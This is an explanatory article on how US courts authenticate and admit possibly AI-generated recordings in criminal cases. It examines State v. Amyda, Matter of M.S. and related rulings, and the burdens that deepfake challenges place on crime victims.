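# AI-generated evidence in criminal trials: authenticity, admissibility and the concerns of crime victims

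## How criminal courts decide what evidence a jury may see

A criminal court can accept a fabricated recording as genuine or reject a genuine one as fabricated. Either error can lead a jury to convict an innocent person or acquit a guilty one, depending on which side offers the recording. Courts have long dealt with forged letters and doctored photographs, but a good forgery used to take skill. Software built on artificial intelligence (AI) now lets almost anyone clone a voice or produce a video of an event that never took place. The result is usually called a deepfake, which is an image, video or recording that AI has made or altered and that passes as a record of something real.

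People readily mistake AI-generated material for genuine and genuine material for AI-generated. In a study by Henry Zhuhao Wang, Gino Cerrone and Justin Sevier, whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026), 1,783 adults, including judges and lawyers, sorted 28 images, videos, audio clips and text passages into authentic and AI-generated. They did slightly worse than chance. They tended to accept synthetic images and audio as genuine and to dismiss genuine video and text as fake, and legal training gave no advantage. The study does not give an error rate for trials, where jurors also hear witnesses and learn where a file came from, but it makes it hard to believe that a judge or juror can tell whether an item is authentic from the item alone.

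American law nonetheless leaves the question mostly to judges and juries. The main text is the Federal Rules of Evidence, which have governed trials in federal courts since 1975. Most criminal trials take place in state courts, but most states have modelled their own rules on the federal ones. The House Judiciary Committee's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2025) contains no provision written for AI, so courts apply rules written with paper, tape and film in mind.

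### Judge, jury and three standards of proof

Suppose a woman tells police that her former husband left a voicemail threatening to kill her. Prosecutors charge him with making the threat and want the jury to hear the message. He says the voice is an AI clone. The prosecution is the proponent because it is offering the voicemail as evidence, and the defendant is the opponent. If he offered a recording in which she seems to admit inventing the threat, he would be the proponent of that recording.

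The judge decides whether the jury may hear the voicemail (its admissibility), and the jury decides how much to believe it (its weight). Admitting the voicemail therefore doesn't mean the judge has found it genuine. Rule 104(e) preserves each side's right to put evidence about weight before the jury, so a defendant who fails to keep the voicemail out can still try to persuade the jurors that a computer made it.

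Before the jury hears the voicemail, the prosecution must authenticate it, which means showing that it is what the prosecution says it is. The standard is low. The judge decides only whether a reasonable jury could find it more likely than not that the voicemail is real. Lawyers call this the sufficient-to-support-a-finding standard. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), the group of judges and lawyers that drafts changes to the federal rules, cites the Supreme Court's decision in *Huddleston v. United States* (1988) for its meaning. A judge who suspects the voicemail is a clone must still find it authenticated if a reasonable jury could find that it is real.

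For most other questions of admissibility, the judge must personally be persuaded by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning more likely than not. The Supreme Court set that standard in *Bourjaily v. United States* (1987). Rule 104(a) does not state it, but a proposed amendment would add it. The amendment is open for comment until 15 February 2027 (U.S. Courts, *Request for Comments on Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules and Forms*, 2026). If the former husband calls an audio analyst to testify that the voicemail is synthetic, the judge applies this higher standard to the analyst's method.

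The two standards also differ in what the judge may consider. On a preponderance question, the judge can consider material that the jury may not hear. On authenticity, the judge can count only evidence that the jury will hear, because the jury makes the final decision. In *Deepfakes Reach the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2024), Daniel Capra, the committee's reporter, gives the example of *United States v. Bonds*, in which a federal appeals court held that records lacked authentication because the only support for them was inadmissible hearsay. Hearsay is a statement made outside the trial and offered to prove that what it asserts is true. If an absent neighbour's remark to a police officer were the only link between the voicemail and the former husband, the judge would exclude the voicemail. The hearsay rule does not exclude his own words on the recording, because it does not cover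 a party's own statements when the other side offers them against him.

The standard for conviction, proof beyond a reasonable doubt, applies to the whole case rather than to each exhibit. Jurors who think the voicemail is probably genuine, but are not sure, must acquit if it is the only proof. If phone records and a witness who heard the defendant plan the call also support guilt, they may convict. Duncan Levin, a defence lawyer and former federal prosecutor, told Harvard Law Today that AI adds a new kind of doubt, because a juror can find a witness sincere and still wonder whether the recording is real. He expects the prosecution's burden to feel heavier in practice, even though its definition will not change. He also expects defendants to have more trouble persuading juries with authentic recordings that clear them. These are one lawyer's predictions, but the second is easy to overlook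 because most discussion of doubt assumes that it helps the accused.

The rationale for the low authentication test is that an item does no real damage once a juror finds it inauthentic. A forged voicemail proves nothing about the former husband, so it "just drops from the case", as Capra puts it. On this view, the judge only needs to keep out items that plainly are not what the proponent claims. The argument depends on jurors being able to recognise a fake. Capra accepts that many deepfakes will probably pass the test, and the experiment with 1,783 adults gives little reason to think that jurors will catch them.

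The usual view is that the proponent must support whatever fact makes the item relevant, here that the former husband spoke the words. Johnson (2025) argues that the test is even lower, and that the proponent need support only the claims he or she actually makes about the item. A prosecutor who called the voicemail simply "a message from her phone" would then have to show only that it came from her phone. Courts have mostly not read the rule this way.

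### Authentication under Rules 901 and 902

Under the general test in Rule 901(a), the party offering an item must give the court evidence "sufficient to support a finding" that the item is what that party claims. Rule 901(b) gives ten examples of evidence that is enough. The party may rely on one or combine several, and three are used most often to authenticate recordings.

The simplest example is testimony from a witness with knowledge. The woman can testify that she found the message on her phone that evening and that the file in court sounds the same as what she heard. Another example lets anyone who knows a voice identify it, and she knows her former husband's. This would ordinarily end the argument over authenticity and leave the remaining questions to the jury. Her testimony is good evidence that the message arrived and of how it sounded, but much weaker evidence that a person spoke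 it. Levin says in the Harvard interview that a witness can honestly recognise a voice without knowing whether the recording captured a real conversation.

An item can also be authenticated by its distinctive characteristics, including its contents and internal patterns, taken together with the circumstances. A caller might use a private nickname, or mention a quarrel that only the caller and the recipient knew about. Courts have long accepted this kind of proof for letters and emails. It relies on details a stranger would not know, so it works less well when the suspected forger is close to both people, or when the details are on social media and anyone could enter them into a program.

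The remaining route, Rule 901(b)(9), allows evidence that describes a process or system and shows that it produces an accurate result. An employee of the phone company might explain how its equipment logs each voicemail with a time and an originating number. Lawyers seldom rely on this route alone. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, a 2026 essay, found nineteen federal opinions discussing it between January 2020 and April 2026. The party offering the evidence had used it in only two of them, and thirteen of the nineteen also discussed a witness with knowledge.

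Rule 901(b)(9) also fits awkwardly among the other provisions because it combines authenticity, which is whether a printout really came from a given machine, with reliability, which is whether the machine gets its answers right. In one of the nineteen cases, the dispute was nominally about authentication, but an appeals court considered whether a witness had shown that an Apple AirTag, a small tracking device she had used to follow missing mail, was accurate. Edward Imwinkelried, an evidence scholar, wants the provision repealed because it combines the two questions, but the committee has so far preferred to leave it alone.

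Once the prosecution has produced evidence of one of these kinds, the defendant cannot keep the voicemail out just by calling it a fake. Capra reports that courts have consistently rejected blanket claims such as "my account was hacked", because anyone can say that about anything. He reports that courts require some support for such a claim before they look into it. A draft Rule 901(c) would turn that practice into a formal test for alleged deepfakes.

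Some items need no witness to authenticate them. Since 2017, Rule 902(13) has let a qualified person certify in writing that a record, such as the phone company's log, came from an electronic process that produces accurate results. Rule 902(14) does the same for data copied from a device or file. The proponent must give the other side reasonable written notice and a chance to inspect the record and the certificate. These rules are meant to save the cost of bringing a technician to court when nobody seriously disputes authenticity.

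Certificates under Rule 902(14) usually depend on a hash value, a number that an algorithm computes from the contents of a file. A technician computes the hash of the voicemail on the woman's phone, copies the file, and computes the hash of the copy. If the hashes differ, the files are not identical, and if they match, the files almost certainly are. But if someone had cloned the former husband's voice and played the clone into her voicemail, the hashes would still match, because the technician would have made an exact copy of the fake. Hansen's *Deepfakes May Be Fiction, But They Carry Real Evidentiary Risks In Court* explains that a matching hash ties the copy to the source file but does not prove that the source file depicts real events. Similarly, under the drafting committee's note to the rule, in U.S. Courts' *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules of Evidence*, a defendant can still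 dispute whether he put the information on a hard drive.

A certificate also does not prove who wrote or said something. *How Two New Rules for Self Authentication Will Save You Time* (2016), an article for judges and lawyers, discusses *United States v. Browne*, a prosecution for enticing minors through Facebook. The appeals court held that Facebook's business records could establish which accounts had exchanged messages and when, but not the content of the chats. Prosecutors still had to connect the defendant to an account in the name "Billy Button". They did so with ordinary evidence. He had told police that the account was his, victims who had met him identified him, and the phone he had used to contact them was found at his home.

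### Unfair prejudice, expert evidence and confrontation

Even after relevant evidence is authenticated, a judge may exclude it under Rule 403 when a danger such as unfair prejudice, confusion or misleading the jury substantially outweighs its value as proof. The word "substantially" makes the test favour letting evidence in. The voicemail will upset jurors, but a real threat is upsetting because of what it proves, and that is not unfair. The argument for exclusion is stronger if the message also contains abuse unrelated to the threat, and a judge might have that part cut.

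Rule 403 also limits vague attacks on genuine recordings. Because people know that fakes exist, a dishonest person can dismiss a real recording as fake, an advantage lawyers call the liar's dividend. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules points to two decisions that limit it. In *United States v. Peterson* (2019), an appeals court upheld the exclusion of a demonstration of how easily text messages can be faked, because the defence had not connected it to the messages in the case. In *Lee v. City of Troy* (2021), a civil suit, a court overturned a judgment for the defendant after defence counsel had told the jury, without any basis, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured". These rulings restrict what lawyers may present and argue, but they cannot remove the suspicion jurors already have, and Capra calls it "a mystery" how an evidence rule could.

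Expert evidence faces a stricter test. Rule 702 requires the party calling an expert to show that it is more likely than not that the testimony will help the jury, that it rests on sufficient facts, that its methods are reliable, and that the expert has applied them reliably to the case. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), federal judges assess a method by considering whether it has been tested and peer reviewed, its error rate, whether standards control its use, and how widely specialists accept it. Many states follow *Daubert*. Others, including New York and Washington, keep the older test from *Frye v. United States* (1923), which requires a new scientific method to be generally accepted in its field. Results from a new deepfake detector that has tested well but has few users might therefore be admissible under *Daubert* but not under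 *Frye*.

Together, these standards put the defendant in the voicemail case at a disadvantage. The prosecution can authenticate the recording with one witness who knows his voice. If he wants an expert to tell the jury that the voice is synthetic, he must first persuade the judge that the expert's method is probably reliable, and he or the state must pay for the expert. When a defendant offers a fabricated recording, the prosecution and the victim face the same disadvantage.

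The Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution gives the defendant, but not the prosecution, the right to confront opposing witnesses, which in practice means the right to cross-examine the people whose formal accusations the prosecution uses. In *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009), the Supreme Court applied this right to laboratory analysts, holding that their sworn certificates could not replace their testimony. In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), it held that prosecutors cannot avoid this requirement by having another expert relay an absent analyst's findings to the jury as the basis of an opinion.

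Data that a machine records automatically are different, because no person has made a statement. *How Two New Rules for Self Authentication Will Save You Time* concludes that a certificate may authenticate a record without violating the defendant's right to confront witnesses, but that a written interpretation of the record may well violate it. A technician can therefore certify that the copied voicemail matches the original. If the technician wrote that the voice shows no sign of synthesis, the defence could insist on questioning the technician in court.

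### Four situations that involve AI

If the former husband in the voicemail case did leave the message, his claim that AI made it is false and is unlikely to keep the recording out under the admissibility rules. The greater danger comes later, when jurors weigh the evidence and one of them could decide that no recording can be trusted. That would hurt the woman, who preserved real evidence of a crime against her.

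A fake offered as genuine presents the reverse problem. The prosecutor and the witness who identifies the voice may both sincerely believe it is real, so the authentication test does little to stop it. The fake may also do harm long before trial, because the rules of evidence, apart from those on privilege, do not apply to grand juries, arrest warrants or bail decisions. A fabricated voicemail could put the former husband in jail before any judge considers whether it is authentic.

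A prosecutor might openly offer AI output as evidence, such as the result of a program that compares the voicemail with known samples of the man's voice and reports a probable match. This raises a question of reliability, because the score can be exactly what the program produced and still be wrong. If an expert relies on the score, Rule 702 applies. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules worries about cases with no expert, only a person who "pressed the button" on a face recognition system and has no idea how it works. Rule 702 does not clearly cover that witness, and nobody can cross-examine the program. A proposed Rule 707 would apply Rule 702's reliability requirements to the output.

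Finally, AI-generated material can be part of the crime itself, as when prosecutors charge someone with making a sexual deepfake of a real person or using a cloned voice to threaten or defraud. To authenticate the item, the prosecution must offer enough evidence for a jury to find that it is the file the defendant made or sent, even though the prosecution claims that the file is a fabrication. If the offence requires the material to be artificial, the prosecution must also prove beyond a reasonable doubt that it is, and the defendant may argue that the image is real.

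## State v. Amyda: a sexual abuse video challenged as a possible deepfake

In *State v. Amyda*, decided in October 2026, the Iowa Supreme Court applied the authentication rules to a video of a sexual assault, which was much harder to check than the former husband's voicemail. The victim had slept through the assault, and police never found the device that recorded it. Max Amyda's defence argued that the video could be an AI fabrication. The court unanimously upheld his conviction in an opinion by Justice Edward Mansfield.

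Brown (2026) reports in *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed* that a woman received a video that showed someone sexually abusing her while she was asleep. She recognised her bedroom, her clothing, features of her body and a distinctive tattoo on the man's hand, and she identified him as Amyda. Investigators could not recover the device or establish the file's digital history, so the prosecution had no record of the file's provenance, meaning where it came from and what anyone had done to it. Prosecutors charged Amyda with third-degree sexual abuse.

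Before trial he asked the judge to exclude the video, arguing that the prosecution could not authenticate it and that it was a copy. The judge admitted it and a jury convicted him. The Iowa Court of Appeals affirmed in January 2026, and he took both objections to the Iowa Supreme Court.

### Why the victim's testimony was enough

Amyda argued that the prosecution needed a witness who had seen the recorded events or could explain how the recording was made. These are the two traditional ways of authenticating a photograph or film. Usually, someone who saw the scene testifies that the picture shows it fairly. If nobody saw it, as with an unattended bank camera, a witness can explain how the camera works and how the bank keeps its footage. The prosecution could offer neither kind of witness, because the woman had been asleep and nobody had the recording device.

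The Iowa Supreme Court held that it needed neither. Iowa's Rule 5.901, like the federal Rule 901, allows an item to be authenticated by its distinctive characteristics and surrounding circumstances. The woman's detailed account of the room, her clothing, her body and Amyda's hand was enough for a reasonable jury to find that the video showed what the prosecution claimed.

Iowa's lenient test for recordings predates concerns about deepfakes. In *State v. Talley*, a defendant wanted the judge to apply *United States v. McMillan* (1974), a federal appeals decision that lists facts to prove about a recording, such as that a competent person operated the device and that nobody changed the result. The Court of Appeals of Iowa (2024) replied that Iowa had declined to adopt that list in 1978. Iowa judges ask whether the evidence shows the recording to be accurate and trustworthy, and they describe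 the bar as low.

A practical argument for this leniency is that a man who abuses a sleeping woman and then throws away his phone has himself eliminated both of the witnesses Amyda said the law required. If courts insisted on one or the other, the most careful offenders would be the hardest to convict with their own recordings. But the lenient rule places a burden on the victim, who has to describe her own body to a room of strangers.

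North Carolina's Court of Appeals had reached the same result on similar facts nine months earlier, in *State v. Leggett*. Prosecutors there presented evidence that a man had drugged his wife many times and filmed himself assaulting her after she passed out, according to NC Criminal Law's *Case summaries* (2026). At trial she identified herself and his anatomy in the footage. She had also found the videos in his email account, which linked them to him whether or not anyone recognised what they showed. Brown reports no such link in *Amyda*, so the Iowa prosecutors relied much more on what the woman recognised on the screen.

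### The best-evidence rule and general news about deepfakes

Amyda's other objection relied on the best-evidence rule, which requires a party who wants to prove what a document, recording or photograph contains to produce the original. Despite its name, the rule does not require a party to produce its strongest evidence. It dates from a time when people copied documents by hand, and a copy could contain a clerk's mistake or a forger's change.

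Modern rules are more relaxed because machines copy accurately. Iowa's Rule 5.1003 generally accepts a duplicate unless there is a genuine question about whether the original is authentic. The video was a copy, and Amyda argued that there was such a question. His lawyer pointed to widely publicised deepfakes to show that AI can produce convincing fabrications. The court acknowledged that the danger was growing, but held that speculation alone did not raise a genuine question, because the defence had presented no evidence that anyone had manipulated this video.

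Disputes under this rule are usually more mundane. In *State v. Manning*, a 2025 Iowa case (opinion on FindLaw), the prosecution had a police officer's body-camera recording of surveillance footage instead of the footage itself. The store had sent a detective the wrong time stamps for the original, and he noticed too late to get the right section. An objection there would concern what the copy might have missed. Amyda's objection was different, because if someone had fabricated the original video, even a perfect copy would be just as false.

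The original device could still have helped, since it might have held other takes, location data or the software that made the clip. A court that found a genuine question about authenticity would therefore have had a good reason to want it. Even then, the video might have been admitted, because the federal version of the rule excuses a party from producing an original that is lost, or that no court order can obtain, unless that party lost or destroyed it in bad faith.

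The court's treatment of the news reports seems right. Reports that deepfakes exist apply equally to every recording, so they cannot help a judge tell a doubtful video from a sound one. If they were enough to raise a genuine question about authenticity, any defendant could raise one by citing the news. They do bear on how much reassurance a judge should take from a video that looks authentic.

### Earlier deepfake claims in criminal cases

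Defendants had tried this argument before, without much success. In prosecutions over the 6 January 2021 attack on the US Capitol, lawyers for Guy Reffitt and Joshua Doolin suggested that AI could have created or altered video evidence against their clients. Both men were convicted. In these early cases, as in *United States v. Peterson*, the 2019 case about faked text messages, the claim was little more than a suggestion that technology made forgery possible.

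They are imperfect precedents for *Amyda*, because a public riot leaves an unusual amount of evidence. Police cameras, journalists and rioters filmed the same events from many angles, so a forger would have had to alter many recordings consistently. Reffitt's jury also heard from his son, who had secretly recorded him talking about the attack. An assault in a bedroom may leave only one recording and no one who remembers what happened. A claim that the recording is fake can be just as unsupported there, but the court has far less evidence to check it against.

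### What the victim's recognition can prove

The woman in *Amyda* could testify reliably about her own room, clothing and body. She had slept through the assault, so she could not say from memory that it took place, and the jury had to infer it. If the video shows her real bedroom, her real body and his real tattoo, someone probably filmed him there.

This inference used to be very strong, because filming a scene was by far the easiest way to get footage with all of those details in it. A forger can now give a video generator photographs of a bedroom, a woman and a tattooed hand and ask for a scene that combines them. The details are still evidence, but how strong they are depends on who could have had the photographs. A stranger who found the woman's face online probably wouldn't know what her bedroom looked like, but a former partner or a mutual friend might, and might also have pictures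 of Amyda's hand. Her recognition therefore rules out most people as forgers, but not the people who know them both, who are also the most likely to have a motive.

None of this is a reason to think the video was fake. A forger would have needed pictures of both people and a reason to frame one and humiliate the other. Amyda's appeal has a 2024 docket number, so the video was made by then, when it was much harder to generate a convincing clip of particular people in a particular room than when the court ruled. The result looks sound for a video of that age. The court's reasoning is less convincing for videos made in 2026, but Iowa trial judges will have to apply it to those too.

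The usual reply is that admitting the video decided little, because the jurors were free to reject it. The defence could tell them that police had no device and no file history, and could cross-examine the woman about how well she knew the hand. Brown also notes that the conviction rested only partly on the video.

A defendant can also bring evidence that this particular video was fabricated, beyond evidence about deepfakes in general. He might find the photograph from which someone copied the bedroom, or prove that he got the tattoo after the video's supposed date. He might have messages in which somebody threatened to frame him. An expert whose method satisfied the judge might find signs of synthesis in the video.

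The reply is weaker for an innocent defendant who has nothing of the kind. Examiners do best with the original camera file, and a copy sent through a messaging service has often lost its metadata and much of its fine detail. When the device is missing, he may be unable to show that the video is fake for the same reason that the prosecution cannot trace it. His lawyer may also have less freedom in front of the jury than the reply suggests, because decisions such as *Lee v. City of Troy* let courts stop lawyers from claiming without any basis that a recording is fabricated. The lawyer can still point out what the prosecution has failed to prove.

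The argument that the Iowa court rejected came from a lawyer and relied on news reports. A case would be harder if the defendant himself swore that the scene never happened. Federal Rule 104(d) lets a defendant testify on a preliminary question like this one without exposing himself to cross-examination on other issues in the case. If a sworn denial were enough to raise a genuine question about authenticity, a guilty defendant could raise one by lying, but if it weren't, an innocent defendant with no file to examine might have nothing else to offer. The draft federal Rule 901(c) would set a formal threshold for such challenges, but courts would still have to decide whether a bare denial meets it.

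### A stricter view in New York

Nearly eight months before *Amyda*, New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, had kept out video clips of alleged sexual abuse. *Matter of M.S.* was a family court case about whether a mother had failed to protect her children from her live-in boyfriend, so there was no jury and the standard of proof was lower than in a criminal trial. Weber (2026) reports in *New York's Highest Court Grapples with Video Evidence* that the FBI was investigating a man on suspicion of trafficking in child sexual abuse material. The man said he had hacked into security cameras and believed he had seen a man abusing a young woman. Agents recovered three clips from his computer.

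Outside court, the mother identified her daughter and her own former boyfriend from still images. The daughter told trained interviewers that she had had no sexual contact with him. Neither the mother nor the daughter testified. The family court heard from the FBI agent who had recovered the files and from an investigator who said the living room in the clips matched the family's. It admitted the clips and found abuse. An appeals court affirmed, reasoning that any uncertainty affected how much weight the clips deserved, not whether they were admissible.

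The Court of Appeals reversed on 17 February 2026 because the party offering the clips had not done enough to show that they were real. Chief Judge Rowan Wilson's majority opinion noted that about two and a half years had passed between the theft of the footage and its recovery, and that nobody had testified that the clips were unaltered. Much of the agent's testimony was hearsay. The majority also said that matching a video to a real place is weaker proof now that deepfakes are common, because a video can show a false event in a real room. It did not find that the clips were fake, and it treated the likelihood of alteration as irrelevant.

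Two judges dissented. Judge Troutman objected that nobody had raised deepfakes in the family court or offered any evidence of fabrication. She predicted that "children will be harmed and abusers will escape accountability". Judge Singas thought that the majority had in effect created a presumption of forgery, and that nobody could have faked these clips with the technology available between 2019 and 2022. Her technical point is a good one, because the face-swapping software common by then puts a new face on existing footage, and that alone would not reproduce the family's living room.

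In Iowa, the person in the video testified and the defence could cross-examine her. In New York, nobody in the clips testified, and the girl had denied the abuse. Because of these differences, a New York court could admit the *Amyda* video without contradicting *M.S.* The courts' reasoning is harder to reconcile. The Iowa court found matching details sufficient and expected the defence to bring evidence of fabrication. The New York majority thought AI had made matching details less convincing, and expected the party offering the video to provide more evidence that it was authentic, even if nobody had alleged a fake.

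Weber thinks the New York ruling probably raises the standard for video evidence. *In Deepfake Era, NY High Court Probes Evidence Standards* (Daley, 2026) reports that defence lawyers welcomed the ruling as a "clarion call" for verification. Its reach will depend on whether later courts treat it as a ruling about video in general or about three clips with a very strange history.

### A federal dissent on missing footage

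The federal appeals court that covers Iowa considered a similar argument in July 2026, in a case about footage from a home security camera. Prosecutors had offered the footage against Bailey and Theodora Belt without any testimony about the type of camera or how its software worked. Police had received the recording from someone connected to a potential suspect, not from the server, and it had gaps, the longest at least twenty-two minutes. It did not show the car running over the victim or who was driving when that happened.

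The court declined to rehear the case, and only two judges voted for a rehearing by the full court. In a dissent from that order, published on FindLaw as *United States of America v. Bailey Belt*, a judge argued that the trial court should have excluded the video unless prosecutors laid a better foundation. The judge relied on the *McMillan* list, which Iowa's state courts have refused to adopt, and wrote that rapid advances in AI video called for courts to be "more stringent in considering foundation".

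Under the dissent's approach, the court in *Amyda* would probably have excluded the video, because prosecutors could not show who operated the camera or how the file was kept. But most of the dissent's complaint about the Belt footage has little to do with AI. Someone should have had to explain the twenty-two missing minutes even if deepfakes did not exist, and proof that the remaining footage was genuine would not have explained them.

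## What disputes over authenticity ask of victims

Domestic abuse, sexual assault and stalking often happen without witnesses, so the victim often has to supply the proof. Besner's *When Evidence Can Be Deepfaked, How Do Courts Decide What's Real?* describes a woman in Edmonton, Canada, who for years kept a box labelled "insurance". It held smashed phones, broken eyeglasses and photographs of the bruises her husband had left on her. He thought it held paperwork. Without evidence like that, a court is left with two conflicting accounts of what happened.

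Stalking leaves more evidence, but much of it is on the victim's own phone. The State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary* describes a defendant who kept calling and texting the complainant, and posting about them, despite a protection order. The complainant authenticated the messages by explaining why they seemed to come from the defendant, in part because the complainant knew her voice.

Some victims cannot or will not give that testimony. In *Matter of M.S.*, the New York child-protection case, the girl denied any abuse. The Daily Record (2026) reports that Judge Troutman, who dissented, thought the girl's recorded interview showed distress that cast doubt on the denial. If Troutman was right, the clips were the only way to prove what had happened to the girl, and a strict authentication rule harms such victims most. But if a denial is true, the same rule protects the family from a false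 finding.

### One deepfake claim from the victim's side

Suppose that the former husband from the first section argues that AI produced the threatening voicemail, and his lawyer asks for the original file. The request is reasonable. If the woman had played the message aloud and recorded it on a second phone, the new file would give only the date and time of the copy. The original may carry metadata that an examiner can check, such as the date, time and device. But the original is on a phone that also holds her photographs, medical messages and conversations with her lawyer.

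The Ohio Court of Appeals dealt with a similar request in *State v. McFarland* (2026), although nobody alleged a deepfake. Christopher McFarland faced charges including sexual offences and abduction. The complainant said he had attacked her at home. She had phoned a friend during part of the incident, and her pet cameras had recorded some of it. She gave investigators selected files, some redacted. McFarland's lawyers wanted to confirm the dates and times, so they subpoenaed every device she had used with her phone number over about a month. They later narrowed the request to the original files and call records, but she still refused.

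She relied on Ohio's version of Marsy's Law, a state constitutional amendment that gives crime victims rights, including the right to refuse a defendant's discovery requests (pretrial requests for information). Two of the three judges held that this right gives way to a defendant's right to compel evidence for his defence. They reasoned that she had made her devices relevant by giving investigators files from them.

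The judges did not let the defence search the devices, saying that such a search "invites a fishing expedition". They ordered the woman to hand the devices to the State, where police would copy everything on them. The State would then give the defence the originals of the files she had individually chosen and already supplied, with their metadata, and the call and video logs from the day of the alleged attack. Judge Sheehan, dissenting, would have weighed the victim's right to refuse against the defendant's need for the material, but agreed that the subpoena was too broad.

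A deepfake claim would give the defence a reason to ask for more than McFarland received. The original file cannot rule out that someone played a cloned voice into her voicemail, so an examiner would search the rest of the phone for a voice-cloning app, saved samples of McFarland's speech or visits to a cloning website. The State could run that search and report only what is relevant to the claim. The police would then have access to the woman's private messages but the defence would not, and the defence would have to rely on the State to search properly.

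A victim who provides a voice message as evidence may have to testify twice. At a hearing before trial, the lawyers could ask how she saved the message, who else used her phone and whether she had ever tried voice-cloning software. The defence could then compare her answers with her testimony at trial, and small differences can make an honest witness seem unreliable.

A dispute over authenticity may require an expert. Delfino (2025) writes in *Deepfake Evidence Battles May Exacerbate Justice Inequities* that forensic examination can cost tens of thousands of dollars. Axios' *Courts aren't ready for AI-generated evidence* (2025) reports that there are too few analysts to check suspected fakes. In a prosecution, the victim does not pay for the State's expert, but she cannot make the State hire one. If she seeks a protection order in civil court, she is a party and may have to pay for her own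 expert. Delfino proposes that whoever offers a deepfake as evidence, or alleges that evidence is one, should normally pay first. A judge could shift the cost if that person showed both hardship and a good-faith basis for the claim. The proposal would discourage baseless accusations, but it would help a poor defendant only if he already had some support for his claim.

All of this takes time. McFarland's trial had been due to start on 23 February 2026. The appeal court ruled on 12 March, and the Supreme Court of Ohio declined to hear the case on 9 April, according to its *Case Announcements* (2026). The complainant had brought the appeal herself, so defending her privacy helped to prolong the case. In the New York case, the girl turned 18 and left foster care during the proceedings, according to the New York Court of Appeals' *Matter of M.S. (M.H.)*.

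Nobody seems to have counted how often victims face claims that their evidence is a deepfake, though *Amyda* is a documented example. Doughty Street Chambers, a group of English barristers, expects defendants to challenge voice messages and phone recordings in sexual offence cases, which would distress complainants and add hearings to an already backlogged Crown Court. This is a prediction by experienced practitioners, who cite no English case in which it has happened.

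### The prosecutor's case and the victim's rights

The parties to a criminal case are the government and the defendant. The prosecutor decides whether to bring charges, play the recording or pay for an expert. If a claim that the recording is a deepfake looks likely to worry a jury, the prosecutor can offer the defendant a plea to a lesser offence. The victim may disagree with all of these choices, but she is a witness and does not control the case.

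The victim and the prosecutor usually want the same thing. *In re State*, a summary by the National Crime Victim Law Institute, describes a 2020 Texas ruling that prosecutors may themselves challenge a defence subpoena for a victim's phone. In a 2022 Texas case, prosecutors told a complainant's parents to stay away from a hearing about their daughter's phone. The judge then ordered the parents to bring in the phone and its passwords for him to inspect. An appeals court overturned the order because nobody had asked the family whether there was a less intrusive way to get the messages.

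The main federal law on victims is the Crime Victims' Rights Act. It covers only federal and District of Columbia offences, so most victims of domestic violence depend on state law. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Crime Victims' Rights Act*, victims have a right to timely notice of public court proceedings and a reasonable right to confer with the prosecutor. They also have a right to be heard, which many use to make a victim impact statement at sentencing. That right covers public hearings on release, pleas, sentencing and parole, but the Act does not list hearings on whether a video is genuine.

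The victim may usually attend such a hearing, even if she will also testify. The judge can exclude her only on clear and convincing evidence that hearing other witnesses would materially change her testimony. That could matter in a case like *Amyda*, where the defence might argue that an expert's account of the video would shape what she claims to recognise.

The Act gives her no right to argue that the recording is real, but other parts of it could help her indirectly. Her right to respect for her dignity and privacy might support a request to limit who sees a sexual recording, and her right to proceedings without unreasonable delay might support a request for an early ruling on authenticity. If the judge refuses, she can petition an appeals court, which must decide within 72 hours. But a breach of the Act is never grounds for a new trial, and the Act does not limit the prosecutor's discretion.

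Several states go further on discovery. California voters adopted a version of Marsy's Law in 2008 that lets victims "refuse an interview, deposition, or discovery request" from the defendant, according to the law firm Severson & Werson. The firm also reports a ruling that this right covers only the criminal case, not the couple's divorce. A victim could therefore refuse to give the defendant her phone in the prosecution and still face his demand for it in family court. According to NCVLI's *Protecting Victims' Privacy Rights* (2024), North Dakota and South Dakota also let victims refuse discovery, while states such as Michigan and Texas promise respect for privacy and dignity in general terms. None of the provisions it lists gives victims a say in authenticity rulings.

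When the authenticity of a recording is disputed, it seems better for the victim to testify about it than to have her own lawyer argue that it is genuine, provided that the prosecutor actually calls her. The judge can then hear what she knows, and the defence can test it. There is a case for letting her lawyer argue the point, because she may know more about the recording than anyone else in the courtroom and suffers much of the harm if the judge excludes it. But her account is often the very thing in dispute, and a defendant who already faces the State would face a second opponent.

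### Limits on searching a victim's phone

The positions victims' organisations have taken mostly concern phone searches. NCVLI warns that police who take a whole phone may have to disclose all of it, because prosecutors must give the defence any material evidence that favours the accused. It suggests that a victim share individual items instead, by printing pictures, taking screenshots, saving files to a drive or paying a company to extract particular data.

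This is good advice for protecting privacy, but some of it weakens the evidence. A screenshot shows what was on a screen but not where the message came from, and almost anyone can fake one. Saving the original file to a drive is better because the file may keep its embedded metadata, although careless copying can change its dates. Professional extraction is probably best for both privacy and evidence, if the victim can pay for it.

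In *People v Leonard* (June 2026), the Michigan Court of Appeals decided how much of a complainant's phone a defendant may see. Three people had accused the defendant of sexually abusing them as children more than 25 years earlier. They let the sheriff's office copy their phones, signing forms written for suspects that authorised "a complete search". The detective told them he would look only for messages about the case. The defendant then asked for all the data.

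The court refused. If the defendant pursued the matter, the judge would have to review the data privately before the defence or its expert saw any of it. The complainants would also have a chance to discuss "the least intrusive method" of finding what was relevant. The court drew on the Texas ruling about the parents and on a 2020 decision in which Minnesota's Supreme Court blocked an order sending a complainant's phone to a defence expert.

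Under the Michigan approach the judge sorts the data, whereas the Ohio court relied on the State to do it. A judge can easily recognise a text message about the case, but probably not traces of a voice-cloning program. For a deepfake claim, a neutral expert who reports to the judge seems better. The Texas court had raised that possibility, but it would add cost and delay.

The *Police, Crime, Sentencing and Courts Act 2022* covers an earlier stage, when police ask for the phone. Throughout the United Kingdom, it lets police extract data from a phone that its user has volunteered, if the user agrees to the extraction. The officer must reasonably believe that the phone holds information relevant to a reasonable line of enquiry, and must be satisfied that extraction is necessary and proportionate. If the search risks collecting unneeded information, the officer must first consider whether there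 is a practicable way to avoid that.

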